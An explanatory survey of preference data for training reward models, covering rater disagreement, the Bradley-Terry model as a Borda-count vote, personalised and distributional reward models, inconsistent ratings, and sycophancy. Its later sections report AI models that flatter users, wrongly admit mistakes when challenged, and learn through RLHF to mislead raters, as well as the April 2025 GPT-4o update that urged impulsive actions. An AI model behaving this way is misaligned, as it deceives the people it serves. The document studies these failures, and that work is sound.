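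Adding examples from related languages with more training data, such as Hindi, improved the results. With one reward model, it raised accuracy in Bodo by 12.81% over using no examples. The gains depended heavily on which examples were chosen, and the best existing selection method fell 10.13% short of the paper's method. But the paper's method requires training a separate search model on labelled answers in the target language, which takes more than a handful of labels.

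Defaults can also favour some people's opinions over others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score possible answers to American opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers that 60 demographic groups had given. The scores best matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups was broadly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Elle found no evidence that changing the prompt to steer the models towards particular groups overcame their biases. Hong and colleagues likewise found that ordinary reward models didn't benefit from examples in the prompt, unlike the one they had trained to use them.

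Matching an individual's wishes is even harder. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a Qwen3-4B judge received a description of a user and had to pick which of two texts better fitted that user's style. It was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The experiment counted the text that shared more words with a reference text as the better fit, which is only a rough substitute for asking the user.

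In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers who had tried a tool that writes personalised reports on scientific papers. The participants found 73% of its output satisfactory. When judge models tried to predict these ratings, none did better than always guessing the most common rating.

Training on ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from trained reward models and strong judge models both correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Disagreement among raters may partly explain the low correlation, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

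## Do raters want the same thing?

Raters want the same thing only up to a point. Two people who compare the same pair of answers usually agree about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they chose at random. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but a lot of it seems to come from differences in what people like, which are hard to represent with a reward function that gives each answer a single number.

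### How often do raters agree?

The rate depends on the task and on whose choices the researchers compared. The table adds two studies to the well-known figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which tested models trained on open datasets, had two raters judge each of 119 examples. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four labels for each pair of answers.

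| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of raters | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | about 63% |
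| *HREF* | Raters with one another | 67.0% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Raters with one another, half credit if only one called a tie | 72% |

The 63% is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, whereas Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed written instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. That may explain part of the gap in agreement, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

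Choosing raters carefully doesn't seem to guarantee agreement. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about as often as the people they hired did. In Ouyang's study, raters who didn't have to pass a screening test agreed with one another more often than those who did. Agreement depends more clearly on the kind of task. In *HREF*, it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of instruction.

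In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement in two larger datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used in their experiments, has 10,461 pairs of answers and labels from 227 people, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters chose different answers, with at least one having more than a slight preference, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

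The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with high disagreement among raters, so a developer who trains on it sees more agreement than there was.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 answers scored by a much broader group of 1,500 people from 75 countries. It deliberately includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. But each participant wrote their own prompts and scored the answers, so the dataset doesn't provide an agreement rate like the ones in the table. It is more useful for testing whether a model can learn what a particular person likes.

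### Why do they disagree?

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, divides the causes into the material, the task and the raters themselves. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, because a model can only learn the systematic kind. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes by reading pairs on which raters had disagreed:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
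| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One pair can have several causes, and the table omits two that each account for 5% or less.

An unclear prompt can have two good answers. Someone asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt, ready for input. The raters who disagreed may have imagined different users.

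Length and style are more a matter of taste. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Raters tend to favour longer answers, but they often disagree about how much detail they want.

Raters' values affect which answer they prefer when a prompt is sensitive. One MultiPref prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other began to list some. Disagreements over values are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so how often they appear depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose.

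The last row of the table concerns mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or consider minor. None of the categories covers a rater who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. The evidence is therefore too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements reflect individual taste and not rater error. The table shows what raters could reasonably have disagreed about, but a rater can still choose carelessly between two answers that differ in length, for example.

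Collecting more labels per pair helps with careless mistakes, but it only measures a difference in taste or values more precisely.

### How accurate could a reward model be?

If raters disagree, even a perfect reward model will sometimes fail to predict a particular rater's choice. Suppose that every pair of answers splits raters in the same proportions, with a share $q$ preferring the more popular answer. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, so the agreement rate is

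$$A = q^2 + (1 - q)^2 \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The best predictor always picks the more popular answer and is right with probability $q$. An agreement rate of 73% limits its accuracy to about 84%, and a rate of 63% limits it to about 75%. The 75% figure also assumes that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers split in the same proportions, which is doubtful.

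The best predictor's accuracy is highest, at 84%, if raters split in the same proportion on every pair. It is lowest if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time, because $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$, but the best predictor would be right only 73% of the time. Any other mix of splits with 73% agreement puts the ceiling between these two values.

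Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters whose labels they were trained on. That is either close to the best accuracy possible or more than ten points below it, depending on how the raters' disagreement is spread across pairs of answers.

On pairs of OpenAI's summaries with enough labels, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. If raters were split in the same proportion on every pair, agreement should rise to about 78%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly divided, it shouldn't rise, because a majority vote on an evenly divided pair is still random. The observed rise is close to the first prediction, so if the researchers' tastes were like the raters', the ceiling for those summaries was probably near the top of its range, and the reward models still had room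 to improve.

The ceiling applies to predicting one person's label, which also varies because that person is not always consistent. A reward model at the ceiling would correctly predict the more popular answer in every pair, but it could still be a poor guide to what a policy should write.

### What does a single score leave out?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly with a gap between the scores of

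$$\log \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

A policy that only maximises reward will then always give A. The other 40% of people never get the answer they prefer, even though the reward model predicted their share correctly.

A KL penalty can preserve some variety. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. GRPO's advantages don't depend on how narrow the majority was. In a group with four copies of A and four of B, the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B whether their rewards differ by 0.405 or 4.

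The score gap also can't show why the choices split. Every rater may be nearly indifferent and lean towards A, or 60% may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. Always giving A would do little harm in the first case but a lot in the second.

With three answers, one score each may not even be able to reproduce the majorities. Imagine three equally large groups of raters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
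| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match each of these majorities, the Bradley–Terry model needs a gap of $\log 2$, or 0.693. But the three gaps have to cancel out:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

and three times 0.693 is 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split every time. More comparisons wouldn't help, and no rater has been inconsistent. The example shows that such cycles can occur, not that they are common among answers from language models.

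Reward models also handle divided opinion worse than they need to. A model that had learned the 60/40 split would give A and B similar scores, so a small gap should indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the gap separated pairs with strong disagreement from pairs with agreement, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority choice made little difference.

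Judge models also fail to reflect disagreement among raters. A judge given Arena-Hard's instructions picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge as a reward function would be taking a side in these disagreements without noticing.

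### Fitting a reward model as a vote

A voting rule combines many people's choices into one ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which voting rule the Bradley–Terry model follows. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

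They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

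| Answer | Share preferring it, against each rival | Borda count, averaged over rivals | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A wins both of its contests, but B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored highest. A developer who includes another answer can therefore change which of the others scores highest, even when no rater changes their mind.

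*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. The result has some merit, though, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of raters. The problem is that a developer who fits a reward model has adopted this voting rule, probably without knowing it.

The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the Borda count of B would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

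Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose one point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it adds 1.2 points on average, but four out of five raters vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

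Asking people to score each answer would in principle recover the average. But that assumes one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's. It also gives extra weight to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Predicting a range of scores

Developers can train a reward model to predict how much raters differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The developer can then inspect answers whose scores vary widely, or train the language model cautiously by using a score from the low end of each answer's distribution as the reward.

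They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, mixed together without marking which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, and used the bottom 1% of that distribution as the score, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on this cautious scoring. Without it, the model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

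Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, their version was as accurate as an ordinary reward model and scored 0.615 at spotting divided opinion. An earlier version that used only the direction of each choice scored 0.549, and its accuracy was barely above chance. These results fit the proof in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both an answer's average score and its spread. Even 0.615 is closer to guessing than to reliable detection, so a developer would still need people to review the pairs the model flags.

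### Should everyone have their own reward model?

Another response is to stop combining people's preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who came back two years later to talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was trained on all the PRISM ratings. The second, a personalised version, was trained on the same ratings but had a small set of extra parameters for each participant. The third received a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth had no training on PRISM.

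| Version | Share of trials in which participants chose its first answer |
| --- | --- |
| Personalised training | 31.8% |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No PRISM training | 22.0% |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general liked. The difference between the top two versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. After full conversations, participants rated the personalised version only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on everyone. PRISM averages about 46 scored answers per participant, far more than a tutorial's two or three, but even that many produced only a small improvement.

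Personal taste may matter more than this experiment could show. The models that wrote the original PRISM answers had instructions to stay under 50 words, so participants had little chance to reveal how long they like answers to be. Length was the most common source of disagreement in Zhang's samples. The experiment also tested only one method of personalised training, on a model with 8 billion parameters.

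Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using the person's background and stated wishes. Given the participant's four conversations, it ranked the versions almost exactly as people did overall. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings in the same trial. A judge model can therefore predict raters' overall preferences well even when it predicts individual preferences much less accurately.

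Reward models for groups need less data from each person. But Sun and colleagues point out that the developer must define the groups in advance and usually has to retrain when a new kind of rater appears. People within a group also disagree.

### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

If every reward model follows some voting rule, it makes sense for a developer to choose the rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that none of these training objectives is neutral about whose preferences count. One alternative, max-min, trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

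Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 40% value them the other way round. Everyone values a compromise, C, at 0.55. A has the highest average value, 0.6. Under max-min, which maximises the value to the worst-off group, the best choice is C, because an even mixture of A and B gives each group only 0.5. C would still be the max-min choice if the second group were 1% of the population instead of 40%. People would disagree about whether that is fair to minorities or gives them a veto, and more data can't settle the disagreement.

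Elections also differ from training in that voters choose from a short list of candidates, whereas a policy can produce an enormous number of answers, and those answers change as training goes on.

### Is a shared average good enough?

Defenders of a single reward model can reply that many of its uses don't involve divisive choices. Nearly everyone prefers a correct summary to a garbled one. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues also supports them. If people's differences amount to independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their average value. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the noise condition, because opinions differ much more about one kind of answer than about others.

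Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the ratings of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, which fell only to 69.6% for the group left out. A separate group of raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from. But both sets of raters came from the same hiring companies, so these results provide little evidence about people those companies would not have hired.

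A shared average looks adequate for removing answers that almost everyone dislikes, but using it to choose between good answers is much harder to justify. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, raters agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but 72% of the time on which of two answers was better. Chance may explain part of that difference, since two people who each accept 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time.

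### When several answers are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hidden Consensus* that methods built for diversity can also fall short, because they may model many kinds of rater and still choose one answer per prompt. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

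Their study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts about sensitive local subjects. Three people judged each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more people, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most of its judges accepted.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers, close to the observed 79%. That figure therefore can't show that the extra answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, the most popular answer gave practical advice, but two of the three people also accepted one that explained the tension between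 national identity and business habits.

A reward function can give two answers equal scores, and a policy with a KL penalty can then keep giving both. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they didn't test how often this happens. But they are right that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the rater would have been happy with either answer. Across many raters, such choices may split near 50/50 and produce similar scores, but one comparison from one rater isn't enough to tell an arbitrary choice from a firm preference.

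### One author's examples

A developer who scores a few examples alone can't tell which of their choices are unusual, because nobody else has labelled the pairs. If 84% of raters favour the more popular answer in every pair, a typical developer will side with the majority on all five pairs in a set of five only 42% of the time. With a 75% majority, the chance is about 24%.

A hand-written function that passes those five tests matches the author's taste on them. A reward model fitted to the same labels may learn that taste as if everyone shared it. If the author preferred the shorter answer each time, the labels don't show whether other people would have wanted more detail. A judge model may follow the examples or fall back on its defaults, and either may differ from what the policy's users want.

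The author can most safely score examples alone when one answer is plainly wrong or useless. For the others, the author can ask a second person to pick the better answer without seeing the original labels. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, there is a 79% chance that they will disagree on at least one of five. If they disagree because one of them missed a mistake, they can correct the label. If they prefer different lengths, the author has to either choose whose preference to follow or leave length out of the score.

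## Do ratings show what raters want?

A rating records what someone chose or scored at one moment. The same person might choose differently on another day or after checking the facts. Even consistent ratings can reward the wrong thing, for example if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

### The same person, three days later

The simplest way to test whether ratings show what raters want is to have people rate the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

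With so few comparisons, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a changed choice, so the rate of outright reversals was probably below 32%.

Suppose a person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$ each time. The formula for agreement between two raters also applies to one person's repeated choices, and an agreement rate of 68% gives $q = 0.8$. A reward model that always predicted the usual favourite would still get one in five of this person's recorded choices wrong. At the same agreement rate, a developer who labelled five pairs alone and repeated the exercise three days later would have an 85% chance of changing at least one label.

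Inconsistent raters can also appear to have different tastes. Two people with identical tastes who each picked the shared favourite 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs, which is about how often different raters agreed in *HREF*. The tasks differ, so the match proves nothing about *HREF*, but the example shows why agreement between raters is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure how often each rater repeats their own choices.

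### What might lie behind a rating?

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered only because someone had asked. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference while answering, so their choices differ when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

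In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They sort ratings into four types, with examples from PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Scores one person gave the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No real attitude | The person has no view but has to enter a score | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
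| Preference built on the spot | The person judges by whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task or the answer | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not yet a firm one | 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing with a political statement about insurrection |

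Ghafouri and colleagues would discard ratings that reflect no attitude, or give them less weight. They would treat preferences formed on the spot with caution, and fix the rating task when it produces artefacts. They would use methods that represent different people's tastes only for genuine preferences.

Asking each rater twice doesn't show whether different raters interpret the instructions the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, not because their values differ.

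### How strong is the evidence?

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real attitude in 25 of these cases, formed a preference on the spot in 14, and had a genuine but unsettled view in 1. They attributed the other 4 to an artefact.

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into the "no real attitude" group. The researchers see this as support for their categories, but it partly results from how they sorted the cases, since they put cases in that group partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also started from cases with large differences, so the 44 cases don't show how often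 people contradict themselves. A person's use of the scale may also change if later answers alter their idea of what deserves a 50.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs they had rated. This figure is hard to interpret because the search matched pairs by their prompts, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. Of the 136 conflicting pairs the paper lists, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers.

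In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, not how good answers were. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three made equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 observations on those three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

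The wording may not have caused these differences. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so some people might have changed their scores by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. The prompts also may not have been fully equivalent. One researcher alone decided which ones were, and the average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, which may mean that raters saw a real difference between them.

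### Would removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The measure behind this result doesn't use repeated ratings. It takes a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and calculates

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's scores}}$$

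A low value means the person scores prompts on the same theme similarly, but those prompts can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose five privacy prompts range from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking. A rater who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 has a within-theme variance of 1,170. A rater who scores them all 90 has a variance of zero and counts as perfectly consistent, although the first rater may have read the prompts more carefully.

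Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters are more permissive. Part of this pattern could come from how consistency is measured, since raters who score every prompt on a harmful theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Removing either half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the difference between the two groups.

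The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts together out of about 150, so using only the more consistent raters may have changed fewer than 18.6% of the verdicts. Using any half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, and the paper doesn't include a random half for comparison.

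Even if filtering changes many verdicts, the new ones aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting ratings in this way improves reward models.

### Carelessness and noise

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording of prompts. This doesn't rule out inattention, because someone can pass a few checks and still rate a greeting carelessly. The "Hello" ratings are useless whether the person was bored or had no opinion. The cause matters more for the role-model question, where a careful rater could defend either score.

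Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that they would make it harder to distinguish a rating that contains no information from one that depends on how the question was asked.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that better models of the same comparisons would be enough. He adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

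$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\eta + \beta\,(r_a - r_b)\big)$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores the rater would give after considering everything relevant, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default leaning, such as a preference for a familiar format. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can change from pair to pair. If $\eta$ is zero, 60% of raters choose the better answer when the score gap is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 1, and also when the gap is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The recorded choices therefore look the same whether the answers are nearly equal or one contains a serious mistake that few raters notice.

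Extra labels help less when raters are less attentive. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ measures attention, so raters who are a tenth as attentive must provide about a hundred times as many labels.

If raters are more careful with some pairs of answers than others, a reward model can reverse the true order of the answers. Suppose careful raters would score answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0.

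| Pair | True gap | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right in every comparison. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks answers by their Borda count. That count is 52.5% for A and 54.9% for B, so the model ranks B first.

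Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally separate scores, attention and default leanings, however flexible the model is. Other information, such as how long people take to choose, might help. Response times helped in an experiment on visual judgements that he analysed, but they didn't help Kaufmann and colleagues with real comparisons of language model answers. Xing also found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, contain more cycles than chance would produce. Uneven attention could explain these cycles, but so could groups of people with different tastes.

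### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat assistants and found it in all of them. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

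To see whether human ratings contributed, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic model to these differences to predict which answer the rater preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

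No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

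But users are often right, and then a good answer should agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied agreement with users in three sets of human comparisons. They used a language model to score how strongly each answer challenged or endorsed the user's claim, and to assess whether the claim was valid. On 299 test examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

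| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' lean towards agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that people train models to flatter them. But in Chatbot Arena, the lean was stronger for invalid claims about morality or relationships (23.4 points) than for valid factual claims (14.2 points). For the same kind of invalid claim, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The difference between datasets may come from the raters, their instructions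 or the prompts.

If users are right in most of the training comparisons, so agreeing with them is usually appropriate, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. Training can then push the policy towards agreeing with false claims as well.

A judge model can introduce the same problem without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used rubrics to instruct a judge to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model on its scores with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played down the same qualities. They had picked these qualities because they were likely to cause sycophancy, and qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

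People often like answers that flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use sycophantic models again. Participants also trusted these models more and thought they were less biased.

A confident tone can mislead raters too. Hosking and colleagues found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Training can exploit such weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that their trained models became more convincing to people with limited time to check the answers, but not more correct.

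### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed this behaviour and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

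The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

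The thumbs data were probably not the only cause. The update also changed the model's memory of users and its training data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

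OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These results and most of the automated tests were good, but no test used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. If people give higher ratings to flattering answers, asking more people for the same kind of rating won't expose the problem.

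### Are preferences the right target?

OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had seemed to like. Calling the withdrawal a correction requires a standard for good answers other than how users rate them at the time.

One possible standard is what people would prefer if they had enough time and information. Xing defines his true scores in roughly this way. Under this standard, preferences are still the target, and hasty ratings are poor measurements of them. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on many questions people have no settled preference until someone asks, and that asking helps shape the preference. In such cases, more thought may not lead to a single answer, because the answer could depend on which considerations came up first.

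*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. The people affected should negotiate those standards. We already judge some professionals this way. A doctor who praises a patient's plan to stop taking a necessary medicine has done badly, even if the patient leaves happy. OpenAI made a similar appeal to standards when it pointed out that its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

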